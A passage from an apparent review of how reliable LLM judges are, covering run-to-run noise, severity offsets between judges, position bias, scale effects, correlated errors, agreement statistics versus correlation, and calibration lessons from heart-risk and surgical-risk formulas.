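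Differences between questions accounted for 55.3 percent of the variance in scores, and differences within questions for the other 44.7 percent. Yagubyan attributes the within-question share to randomness in the judges' output. The within-question standard deviation was about 0.6 points, so the same answer may score 8 on one run and 9 on the next.

The within-question share of 44.7 percent is probably too high to be run-to-run noise alone. Yagubyan also reports intraclass correlations of 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, which imply that noise makes up 42 and 23 percent of their respective variances. The noise share for both judges together should lie between those two figures, so the 44.7 percent may also include differences between the judges, or between the two answers to the same question.

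Like a correlation, the percentages depend on how much the answers differ in quality. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of good answers, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of ten. If the answers' quality had had a standard deviation of two points, the same noise would have made up only about 8 percent of the variance.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, found the same dependence in a related statistic, KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a yes/no checklist rank the answers. KR-20 was 0.52 both for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and for verdicts with no errors. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7 percent, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. For someone who plans to use the judge on other answers, the size of the noise in scale points is therefore more useful than its share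 of the variance.

Yagubyan's head-to-head verdicts were stable on most questions but very unstable on a few. On average, 13.6 percent of the 50 verdicts on a question differed from the most common one. The median was 4 percent for one judge and 6 percent for the other, but on eight of the 29 questions the figure was above 20 percent. Some of this variation may not be random, because the order of the answers changed between trials, and a judge that favours one position could give a different verdict when the order changes. A majority vote of three verdicts matched the majority of all 50 about 90 percent of the time, and it took 11 verdicts to reach 95 percent.

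Setting the temperature to zero lowered the share of dissenting verdicts from 13.3 to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9 to 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. A low temperature doesn't make a judge less sensitive to the wording of its prompt. When Yagubyan reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in five of 20 cases.

Stored responses can make a judge's scores look more stable than they are. In an experiment for *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), the server at first returned copies of earlier responses for 99.8 percent of the repeated scores. The estimated run-to-run noise was zero, and Anand found the cause only because the records included an identifier for each response.

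### Differences in severity

Scores often vary much more between judges than between repeated runs of the same judge. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for AI models in the German public sector, compared ten runs of one judge with the scores of three different judges. For faithfulness, one of its measures, the standard deviation of an answer's scores was 0.043 across runs and 0.100 across judges. For noise sensitivity, another measure, the figures were 0.054 and 0.221. The variance between judges was therefore about five times the variance between runs for faithfulness and 17 times for noise sensitivity. Part of the disagreement was about severity, since Mistral Large 3 gave an average faithfulness score of 0.898 and GPT-4o mini gave 0.823.

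*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) measured how such differences affect a benchmark score. Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each answered the 80 MT-Bench questions ten times. The same five models then scored every answer from 1 to 10, producing 4,000 scores for each model. The experiment also used MindEval, a set of 50 simulated mental-health conversations, each generated five times.

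The default setting in this analysis is the cheapest way to run a benchmark. The model under test answers each question once, and one judge, drawn at random from the five, scores all the answers. At this setting, differences in severity between judges make up over 94 percent of the variance in a model's average score on MT-Bench. With n questions, m generations per question and K judges from a pool of K_tot, the variance of the average is

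σ²_question/n + σ²_generation/(nm) + σ²_residual/(nmK) + (σ²_judge/K) × (K_tot − K)/(K_tot − 1)

The number of questions appears in every term except the one for judge severity. A judge that is half a point too strict on every question is half a point too strict on average, however many questions there are. The scores for GPT-5.2's answers show how much this matters:

| Source of variance | In a single score | In the average of 80 scores |
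|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.634 | 0.0079 |
| Generations | 0.076 | 0.0009 |
| Residual (pattern and occasion noise) | 0.564 | 0.0071 |
| Judge severity | 0.339 | 0.3390 |
| Judge severity as a share of the total | 21% | 96% |

These figures describe the uncertainty in one model's score. A ranking can be more reliable, because a judge that takes the same amount off every model leaves the order unchanged. These judges, however, took different amounts off different models. Compared with the average of all five judges, Claude scored GPT-5.2's answers 0.23 points lower and Qwen's answers 1.14 points lower. Three different models came first on MT-Bench depending on the judge, partly because the top three were only 0.14 points apart in the combined scores. A judge's severity can also change between benchmarks. Gemini was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval.

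Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges, so that each of the five scores 16 of the 80 answers. This cancels the judges' offsets from the five-judge average at no extra cost. For GPT-5.2, it lowers the standard deviation of the benchmark score from 0.60 points to 0.13.

They also tested how often each method's top model differed from the winner on the full data. With five scores per question, this happened in 51 percent of trials with a single judge and 20 percent with rotation. With 50 scores, it still happened about half the time with a single judge, but in only 0.2 percent of trials with rotation.

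### Favouring particular systems

A comparison between two systems removes the judge's general severity but not its tendency to favour one of them. To measure that tendency, Anand had nine judges score 42 systems three times on each question, on a scale from 0 to 5. The systems were 14 models with three prompt configurations each. For a comparison on the same questions with the same judges, the error variance of each system's average is

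σ²_system×question/n_q + σ²_system×judge/n_j + σ²_system×question×judge/(n_q n_j) + σ²_run/(n_q n_j n_r)

where n_q, n_j and n_r are the numbers of questions, judges and runs. More questions or more runs do not reduce the second term, which describes how far judges differ in their treatment of particular systems. Only more judges do.

With one judge and 30 MT-Bench questions, two systems had to differ by about 0.63 points before the difference could be distinguished from noise. Using all 80 questions would lower this only to 0.54. Anand converted 17 published MT-Bench improvements to the same scale and found that all were smaller, with a median of 0.17 points.

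That comparison is somewhat unfair to the papers, because the nine judges included an outdated model and a deliberately weak one. Anand also calculated a reliability coefficient, the share of variance in systems' average scores that reflects differences the judges agree on. For a single judge with unlimited MT-Bench questions, the coefficient was 0.60 when estimated from all nine judges and 0.80 when estimated from the six current ones. It rose to 0.99 in a smaller test where judges compared each of 11 systems' answers with those of a fixed opponent. Judges apparently agree much more about which answer is better than about what score it deserves.

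### Changing the scale

The scoring scale is part of the prompt, and changing it can change a judge's scores even after they are converted to a common scale. Li and colleagues had six models and twelve graduate students score the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Everyone could use fractions, so the shorter scales were not necessarily coarser. The table gives the absolute agreement (the intraclass correlation that penalises offsets) between the average human score and the average model score.

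| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale overall, but not on every benchmark. Its lead over the 0–100 scale was only 0.013, which is weak evidence for preferring it. When Li and colleagues reran Llama and Gemini at other temperatures, agreement on a given scale changed by as much as 0.08, more than the overall gap between the best and worst scales. The human raters also scored the items separately on each scale, so changes in their scores may explain part of the difference between scales.

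A larger test compared each model with itself across the three scales, after converting all scores to a 0–1 range. The average intraclass correlation was 0.96 for moral dilemmas but only 0.74 for MT-Bench answers. Because the models ran at a temperature of 1, run-to-run noise probably explains some of this disagreement. Still, a validation result from one scale may not hold on another, especially for open-ended answers.

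### Why averaging helps only partly

Averaging several scores is the obvious response to noise, and Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, give a formula for how much it can achieve. Suppose k scores of the same answer each have an expected error of μ, which is the offset, and a variance of V around it. Let γ be the correlation between the errors of any two scores. Averaging leaves the offset unchanged. The variance of the average is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

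[kV + k(k − 1)γV]/k² = γV + (1 − γ)V/k

Adding the squared offset gives

mean squared error = μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

Only the last term shrinks as k grows. The middle term is a floor that comes from errors the scores share.

Suppose LLM judges on average score answers half a point higher than people do, so μ² is 0.25. Let V be 1, with 0.2 from differences in severity between judges, 0.2 from errors that all judges share on particular answers, 0.3 from errors on particular answers that are specific to one judge, and 0.3 from run-to-run noise. If we pick a judge at random and run it repeatedly, only the run-to-run noise changes, so γ is 0.7. If we use a different judge each time, everything changes except the shared errors, so γ is 0.2.

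| Number of scores averaged | Error, one judge repeated | Error, different judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.01 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| Unlimited | 0.95 | 0.45 |

In this example, two different judges do better than any number of runs of one judge. But even with unlimited judges, an error of 0.45 remains, and more than half of it comes from the offset.

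The errors of real judges often overlap more than this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer from 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. Averaging k scores with correlation γ reduces variance as much as averaging

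k / [1 + (k − 1)γ]

independent scores would. For these nine judges, that is 2.2 independent scores, and adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/γ, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 pairs. Their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8 percent of the time.

Stronger judges can share more of their errors than weaker ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers, so the three count as about 1.4 independent judges. Five weaker open models had a correlation of only 0.20 and counted as 2.8. But the stronger group's majority vote was right on 93 percent of the pairs, compared with 71 percent for the weaker group. Correlated errors do little harm if errors are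 rare, so independence is a poor reason to choose inaccurate judges.

Amin and colleagues likewise found only modest gains from mixing models. They asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each of 120 online comments toxic, and checked the estimates against ratings from at least 50 members of each group. Asking the same model repeatedly helped little, because its estimates hardly varied. Mixing models from different families reduced the error somewhat, but the best single model often did better than the mixture.

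Combining judges can make their ratings worse. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons. The models' ratings were more closely related to one another than to expert observers' ratings. Combining the models often made their ratings match less well with how much the teachers' students learned, even when the combination included only unanimous ratings.

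### Repeatability without human labels

Researchers can estimate all three kinds of noise without human labels, which makes these experiments cheap, but they need human labels to estimate μ, the offset from human scores. Judges can be highly repeatable and still disagree with people or favour whichever answer comes first. Using a panel of judges doesn't remove the need for human labels. The offsets in *CyclicJudge* are differences from the average of five models, so if all five scored a point too high, every estimate in the analysis would stay the same.

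Anand compared the two kinds of evidence on SummEval, a collection of summaries written by 16 systems and rated by three experts. Going from one judge and ten articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised the reliability coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96. Kendall's correlation between the judges' and experts' rankings of the systems rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. In every configuration, the judges identified between 23 and 32 percent of the experts' top three systems, compared with 19 percent for random choice.

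## Comparisons with human ratings: association, level and agreement

Researchers can compare a judge's scores with human ratings to measure its offset as well as its correlation. Studies that report both show whether judges that rank answers well also score them at the right level.

### Essay grading

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested twelve models on 977 practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Each model scored every essay three times on the exam's 0-to-1,000 scale, and Sunkavalli compared its average scores with those of human graders.

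All twelve correlations were between 0.47 and 0.56, but the offsets ranged from −189 to +30 points. The table shows five of the judges. Root mean squared error is the square root of the mean squared error, so it is in exam points.

| Judge | Correlation | Offset | Root mean squared error | Squared offset as a share of mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 Lite | 0.50 | −23 | 165 | 2% |
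| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.50 | +30 | 183 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.51 | −56 | 170 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.56 | −147 | 216 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | −189 | 243 | 60% |

Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation with human ratings, but nine of the other eleven judges had smaller errors. Judges with higher correlations tended to have slightly larger offsets (r = 0.34), though with only twelve judges this could be chance.

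A model upgrade can change the level of an AI judge's scores without lowering their correlation with human scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5, while its correlation with the human scores was slightly higher. Weighted kappa, which an offset can lower, fell from 0.36 to 0.25. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years would have seen scores drop steeply even if its students wrote just as well.

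The offsets matter most when scores are compared with a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56 percent of all the essays passed on their human scores but failed on their scores from Amazon's Nova Lite, whose offset was −148. Subtracting an offset estimated from 100 human-scored essays reduced these false fails to 10 percent, but the judge then wrongly passed 16 percent.

The correlations on the Brazilian essays are only moderate, at about 0.5, so they don't show a high correlation hiding an offset. The human scores may partly explain this, because they came from practice websites and each essay had only one set of marks. Sunkavalli therefore also used four sets of English essays, with each essay marked by two trained raters. Across the four sets, the best judge's correlation with the first rater ranged from 0.51 to 0.69, and the second rater's correlation with the first ranged from 0.62 to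 0.77. On one set, the best judge had a higher correlation than the second rater, 0.69 compared with 0.62.

The judges were much worse at matching the humans' level. The two human raters' average scores never differed by more than 1 percent of the scale, but every judge scored below the humans on every set, by 1 to 42 percent. On one set all eleven judges, including the one with the best correlation, were at least 24 percent too low. The English offsets also depended on the prompt. After Sunkavalli reworded the rubric, the ranking of the judges from lenient to strict had a Kendall correlation of only 0.56 with the original ranking.

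A judge's offset may also differ between weak and strong essays. On the Brazilian essays, the judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points higher than the humans did and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. Part of this difference is an artefact, because essays with very low human marks include some that got an unusually harsh grader, and a second grader would probably have scored those higher too. To avoid this, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one rater's marks and compared the judges with the other rater. The judges still compressed the scale on two of the four sets, but not on the third, and on the fourth the pattern reversed. Subtracting the same number from every score therefore corrects the offset for some kinds of essay but not for others.

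### High correlations with small errors

Other studies found both high correlations and small errors. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for grammar and translation, compared the average score of three judges with the average of three human raters. The correlation was 0.78, and the judges scored only 0.21 points lower on average, with a mean absolute error of 0.69. *M-GATE* concludes that this offset does not affect its model rankings because the same judges score every model. This conclusion also requires the offset to be the same for every model, which one overall average cannot show.

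*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) had three LLM judges rate whether two database entries describe the same thing. Their Spearman correlations with human scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.92. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.7, had a mean absolute error of 0.23 points. On the same scale, people gave matching pairs an average of 9.8 and other pairs 1.9.

The type of task probably explains some of the contrast with essay grading. Two entries either describe the same thing or they don't, so the ends of the scale have a clear meaning. An essay's content doesn't determine whether it deserves 600 or 750 points, and graders learn where to place it from each other's marks.

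### Peer review

Reviewers' scores for research papers depend on convention in the same way. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), human reviewers for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, gave an average score of 4.3. OpenAI's GPT averaged 6.8, and Llama and Qwen both averaged 7.9. The human reviewers scored accepted papers 1.53 points above rejected ones. The gap was 0.87 points for GPT and close to zero for Llama and Qwen.

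A correlation would show that Llama's and Qwen's scores contain almost no information about which papers the conference accepted, but GPT's problem is harder to detect. GPT's scores had a standard deviation of 1.0, against 1.9 for the human scores. Measured in those standard deviations, the gap between accepted and rejected papers was 0.87 for GPT and 0.81 for humans. On a measure that ignores scale, GPT would therefore look about as good as a human reviewer at separating accepted papers from rejected ones, even though its scores were 2.5 points too high.

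The inflation is greatest for weak papers. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), human reviewers gave clear rejections an average of 3.4, borderline papers 5.4 and clear acceptances 6.8. Given the text alone, both models tested averaged between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group, which was less than half a point above the reviewers for the best papers and more than three and a half points above them for the worst. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) also found less inflation for highly rated papers. Harsh human reviewers could produce some of this pattern, as with the essays, but *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) sorted papers by one human review and used the others for the comparison. Reviews written entirely by language models still gave higher scores at every level of quality, and their scores barely rose from the worst papers to the best.

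Changing the prompt can bring a judge's average score closer to the human average without improving how it ranks papers. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) measured the difference in averages, the mean absolute error and Spearman's correlation for four models. Adding guidance for area chairs, who oversee a conference's reviewers, reduced the difference in averages and the mean absolute error but barely changed the correlation. Adding past scores and an instruction to score lower brought the average closest to the human one but lowered the correlation. A developer who tuned a prompt on the average alone could therefore choose one that makes the judge worse at ranking papers.

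### Judges that accept nearly everything

For pass/fail judges, percent agreement can hide a failure to reject bad items that correlation would reveal. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had six models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Human experts checked nearly 6,000 pieces and found about 7.5 percent invalid, because they were wrong or referred to code that wasn't there. Fourteen models then judged the same feedback. Most accepted over 96 percent of the valid items but rejected less than 25 percent of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, accepting 83.8 percent of the valid items and rejecting 53.5 percent of the invalid ones.

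The table applies the formulas for pass/fail judges to these rates. Its first column is for a judge that accepts exactly 96 percent of valid items and rejects exactly 25 percent of invalid ones.

| | 96% and 25% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 91% | 82% | 92.5% |
| Youden's J | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.24 | 0.25 | Undefined |
| Offset in the pass rate (points) | +2 | −11.5 | +7.5 |

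For comparing models, percent agreement ranks these judges in exactly the wrong order. The correlations are low enough to cause concern, but they are almost the same for two judges with very different offsets.

The typical judge's small offset is also misleading, because it depends on little of the feedback being invalid. Experts accepted 95.4 percent of the feedback from Claude 3 Opus and 86.5 percent of the feedback from GPT-4, a difference of 8.9 points. A judge with a J of 0.21 would shrink that difference to 1.9 points.

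The study's largest error in any pass rate was 17.6 points, and it came from a judge that was too strict rather than too lenient. The judge accepted 75.2 percent of Qwen Coder Plus's feedback when the true figure was 92.8 percent. A majority vote of all fourteen judges didn't help catch invalid items, rejecting only 19.2 percent of them. Jain and colleagues did better by rejecting an item if any four judges objected, and better still by estimating each judge's error rates from human labels.

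### Agreement, kappa and ties

Norman and colleagues used about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges to show how much percent agreement overstates a judge's quality. On MT-Bench, where people had compared pairs of chatbot answers, agreement of about 85 percent corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. Percent agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge, which the study attributes to chance agreement.

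Much of the gap probably has another cause. MT-Bench has three labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie. The agreement figure leaves out every comparison that people called a tie. Kappa appears to include them, since the study puts chance agreement at one-third, which is the rate for three equally common labels. With that rate, 85 percent agreement would give

κ = (0.85 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) = 0.78

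A kappa of 0.48 would mean that the judges agree with people on only about 65 percent of all comparisons. In that case, chance correction accounts for about 7 of the 37 points, and restoring the ties accounts for the other 30.

The results on RewardBench, another set of comparisons, support this reading. People chose one answer from every pair there, so there are no ties and chance agreement is one-half. At that rate, the 95.6 percent agreement of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the top judge, gives a kappa of 0.91, close to the reported 0.90. The study's explanation for the larger gap between agreement and kappa on MT-Bench is that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but three balanced labels give lower chance agreement than two. The judges' main weakness on MT-Bench may therefore be failing to recognise when people see no difference between two answers.

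Neither agreement nor kappa shows whether a judge favours responses in one position. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost the same agreement (82.9 and 82.5 percent) and kappa (0.45 and 0.44) on MT-Bench. When the judges saw each pair in both orders, Pro chose the two positions equally often, but Flash chose one of them 62.5 percent of the time and Qwen 3 8B did so 69 percent of the time. Flash and Qwen were the two most repeatable judges, with coefficients of about 0.99, because each favoured the same position on every run.

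The choice of benchmark also changes which judges rank highly. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but came 20th on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can identify the objectively correct answer. The kappas on MT-Bench were all between 0.38 and 0.51, so a small difference in kappa could move a judge many places.

### Does kappa catch what correlation misses?

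Han and colleagues tested 54 judges in two steps. A judge first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average of three human annotators. It then had to agree with the annotators, as measured by kappa, about as well as they agreed with each other. Thirty-six judges passed the first step, and 27 of those passed the second. They take this as evidence that correlation alone is not enough.

The judges' individual results do not support that conclusion. Of the 36 judges that passed the first step, the nine that failed the second had the lowest correlations, between 0.800 and 0.823. The other 27 had correlations of at least 0.826. Raising the correlation cut-off to 0.825 would have selected the same 27 judges, with no need to compute kappa. The study's example of a judge with a correlation of 0.95 and a kappa of 0.45 is hypothetical, and none of the 54 judges came close to it.

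Annotators and judges compared each answer with a reference answer and gave it no credit, half credit or full credit. These three levels left little room for an offset, such as a judge consistently scoring half a level too high. Still, two of the weaker judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Nemotron-Mini-4B, both had correlations of 0.67, but their kappas were 0.53 and 0.62.

### Repeatable scores and offsets

Tiwari (2026) measured both offset and repeatability in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*. Two small models that run on a personal computer, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored each of 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100, and nine people scored the same answers.

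| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with three identical scores | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Offset | +23.0 | +9.5 |
| Mean absolute error | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Correlation with the human average | 0.28 | 0.34 |

The more repeatable judge had the larger offset and larger errors. Both correlations were low enough to disqualify either judge, so this example doesn't show a high correlation hiding an offset. Noisy human scores don't explain the low correlations, since the average correlation between pairs of the nine people was 0.97. The test is also far from current practice, because the answers came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is very weak by today's standards. Stronger judges might do better.

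The unequal offsets for GPT and Claude models in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* may have affected its comparison between them. On a five-point scale, human raters scored work that people produced with GPT models 0.12 points higher than work produced with Claude models (3.52 to 3.40), while the judge, GPT-5, scored it 0.29 points higher. If the difference in offsets is real, it accounts for more than half of GPT's lead in the judge's scores. The judge's scores also correlated less with the human scores for GPT (0.18) than for Claude (0.48).

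### Easy and hard samples for a correlation

A judge's correlation depends on how much the answers differ in quality, and the size of the effect can be calculated. If the judge's scatter and the slope of its scores stay the same, and the standard deviation of the human scores changes by a factor of u, the correlation changes from r to

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

A judge with a correlation of 0.80 would correlate at 0.55 on answers with half the spread, and at 0.89 on answers with 1.5 times the spread.

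In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, a study of matching database entries, the three judges' scores had correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 with the human scores over all pairs, but only 0.23 to 0.41 among the 50 or so pairs that really matched. People had given nearly all of the matching pairs high scores, so there was little variation for the judges to reproduce. The paper notes that the judges might also have been relying on labels in the prompt, and that the narrow range of scores prevents a firm conclusion. The high overall correlations show mainly that the judges could tell matching pairs from the others, which any user would expect.

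Researchers often deliberately widen the range of scores when they choose answers for people to rate. M-GATE used equal numbers of answers from each score band, although most answers in normal use score near the top. This makes a high correlation easier to achieve. The paper calls the balanced sample a more stringent test, which may be true for absolute error, because a judge can match many top scores simply by being generous. If the balanced sample had one and a half times the usual spread, a correlation of 0.78 would correspond to about 0.64 in normal use. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used similar sampling and warns that the wider range improved its agreement figures.

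Rank correlation can be low even when the judge's scores are close to the experts', as can happen when nearly every answer is good. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* found little rank correlation on some criteria because the judge and the experts both gave scores near the maximum. Most of the judge's scores were within a point of the experts' average.

Kappa has a similar weakness. In *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026), two people marked GPT-5's answers to open-ended mathematics questions from a Japanese school test. They agreed on 70 percent of the answers, but kappa was 0.00. This happens, for example, if one marker passes all ten answers and the other passes seven. The agreement expected by chance is then also 70 percent, so kappa is zero, although neither marker has done anything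 unreasonable.

### When the human ratings are noisy

Random errors in human ratings lower a judge's correlation with those ratings but leave its offset unchanged on average. Researchers often account for the lower correlation by comparing it with the correlation between two people's ratings, but this comparison can make the judge look better than it is.

In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared Claude 3 Sonnet's labels for pairs of sentences with labels from five people. Each label recorded whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement that works for any number of raters.

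| Pairs of sentences | Between people | Between Claude and the majority of people |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed (58%) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Fewer than four agreed (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Over the whole set, Claude seems to match the majority better than people match each other, but this advantage comes from pairs that people disagreed about. It made clear mistakes on pairs where they were unanimous. Elangovan and colleagues also replaced the judge with random labels in a simulation with two human raters. When the two raters disagree, their agreement with each other is zero, so a random label can't agree with them any less. On samples with enough disagreement, random labels can therefore look better than a human rater.

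Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for items with high and low human agreement. This helps find a judge's mistakes, but it is too harsh on judges as a comparison with people. The human figure of 1.00 is true by definition, because they selected the pairs on which all five people agreed. A sixth person would probably have disagreed with some of those labels too.

Part of the illusion comes from comparing the judge with a majority or an average while comparing people with one another individually. An average of several ratings contains less noise than a single rating, so it is easier to correlate with. If any two raters have a correlation of ρ, and all are equally noisy, another rater's expected correlation with the average of k of them is

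ρ × √[k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)]

Several later studies make the uneven comparison. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* reports an average correlation of only 0.158 between pairs of experts, and counts it in the judge's favour that the judge had a higher correlation with the average of all 16 experts. By the formula, an ordinary expert would have a correlation of about 0.34 with the average of the other 15.

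*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* reports an average correlation of 0.301 between its judge's scores and the mean scores of three human raters, and 0.298 between pairs of human raters. It describes agreement between people as the practical upper limit for a judge. The last column below shows what the formula predicts for a fourth human rater.

| Task | Two people | Judge and the average of three people | Fourth person and the same average |
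|---|---|---|---|
| Recreating an image | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Writing to an employer | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Inventing funny acronyms | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

The judge did at least as well as another person would have on the images, and apparently worse on the two writing tasks. With 54 submissions per task, each of its correlations is uncertain by more than 0.2 in either direction. A judge can also exceed the agreement between two people, as this one did on the images. A judge that measured exactly what the raters have in common would correlate at about 0.75 with the average of three such raters.

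The same correction changes the result for M-GATE, which reports that its judges correlate with the human average (0.78) at least as well as individual annotators correlate with each other (0.71). The 0.78 is the correlation between the average of three judges and the average of three annotators. The average of a second panel of three annotators would be expected to correlate with that of the first at 3 × 0.71/(1 + 2 × 0.71), or 0.88, which is higher than the judges' 0.78.

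Sunkavalli avoided the problem by comparing both the judges and a second trained human rater with the same single rater. The best judge had a smaller root mean squared error than the second rater on only one of the four sets of English essays (2.63 points versus 2.74). On the set where every judge was at least 24 percent too strict, the best judge's error was 3.54 points and the second rater's was 1.88.

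## Tests against real events: classifiers and forecasters

When an AI judge and a human grader disagree about an essay, either may be wrong. Forecasts are easier to check. Researchers can see whether a patient had a heart attack within ten years or whether a candidate won an election, so they can measure every part of a forecaster's error without asking anyone's opinion.

### Two heart-risk formulas with the same AUROC

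American doctors use the Pooled Cohort Equations to estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. The formula combines age, sex, race, smoking, diabetes, blood pressure and cholesterol. If the estimate is 7.5 percent or more, national guidelines recommend a statin to lower cholesterol. In 2023 the American Heart Association introduced another formula, PREVENT, based on more recent and more diverse patients.

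Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues applied both formulas to the 2013 records of 193,885 members of a Californian health plan and counted heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease over the next ten years (*PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, 2025). They measured ranking with the C statistic, which extends AUROC to events that happen at different times. Some of the figures below combine their results for four risk groups.

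| | Pooled Cohort Equations | PREVENT |
|---|---|---|
| C statistic | 0.725 | 0.723 |
| Mean predicted risk | about 6.1% | 3.8% |
| Observed rate | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Patients with a predicted risk of 7.5% or more | about 56,000 | 23,589 |
| Predicted risk in that group | about 14.5% | 9.9% |
| Observed rate in that group | about 7.0% | 9.4% |

The two formulas are equally good by the C statistic. But the Pooled Cohort Equations predicted nearly twice as many events as occurred and put more than twice as many patients over the treatment threshold as PREVENT did. Patients with predicted risks between 7.5 and 10 percent had an event rate of 4.5 percent, which is below the guidelines' 5 percent threshold for considering a statin. The error would hardly change the Brier score either. Because the events are rare, an offset of 2.8 percentage points adds only 0.0008 to a score of about 0.03.

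Treatment explains part of the offset. About half of the patients started a statin during the ten years, which lowers risk, but the formulas aim to estimate risk without treatment. Among patients who never took a statin, the Pooled Cohort Equations were nearly right for predicted risks between 5 and 10 percent and too high only above that (17.0 percent predicted, 13.3 percent observed), while PREVENT was mostly too low. This comparison is also flawed, because patients who had a heart attack in the first year had little time to start a statin, so the untreated group includes a disproportionate number of early events. The C statistics were almost identical in this group too (0.778 and 0.777), so they don't show which formula is better calibrated.

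*Estimation of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Among Patients in the Veterans Affairs* (Vassy, Lu and colleagues, 2020) found that the Pooled Cohort Equations overestimated five-year risk among 1.67 million veterans. Refitting the formula to the veterans' own records improved its calibration but barely changed the C statistic for white men, which rose from 0.66 to 0.67. Among white men aged 40 to 79, 18.6 percent (about 211,000 people) were above the treatment threshold under the original formula but below it under the refitted one. A health system that monitored only the C statistic would have seen almost no difference between the formulas, even though switching would change the treatment recommendation for nearly a fifth of these men.

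AUROC doesn't reveal the direction of an offset either. In *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models*, a study of 63,845 Chinese men, the two American formulas had C statistics of 0.675 and 0.685. But there were 35 percent fewer events than the Pooled Cohort Equations predicted and 29 percent more than PREVENT predicted.

### A cut-off for heart surgery

EuroSCORE estimates a patient's chance of dying from a heart operation. In the 2000s, some medical teams considered patients with scores above 20 percent too frail for open surgery on the aortic valve and gave them a new valve through a catheter instead. Kalavrouziotis, Li and colleagues (2009), in *The European System for Cardiac Operative Risk Evaluation (EuroSCORE) is not appropriate*, checked the scores of 1,421 patients who had undergone the open operation at a Canadian hospital. The average predicted risk was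 about 12 percent, but 4.6 percent of the patients died. Among the 237 patients with scores above 20 percent, EuroSCORE predicted that 38.7 percent would die, but 11.4 percent did.

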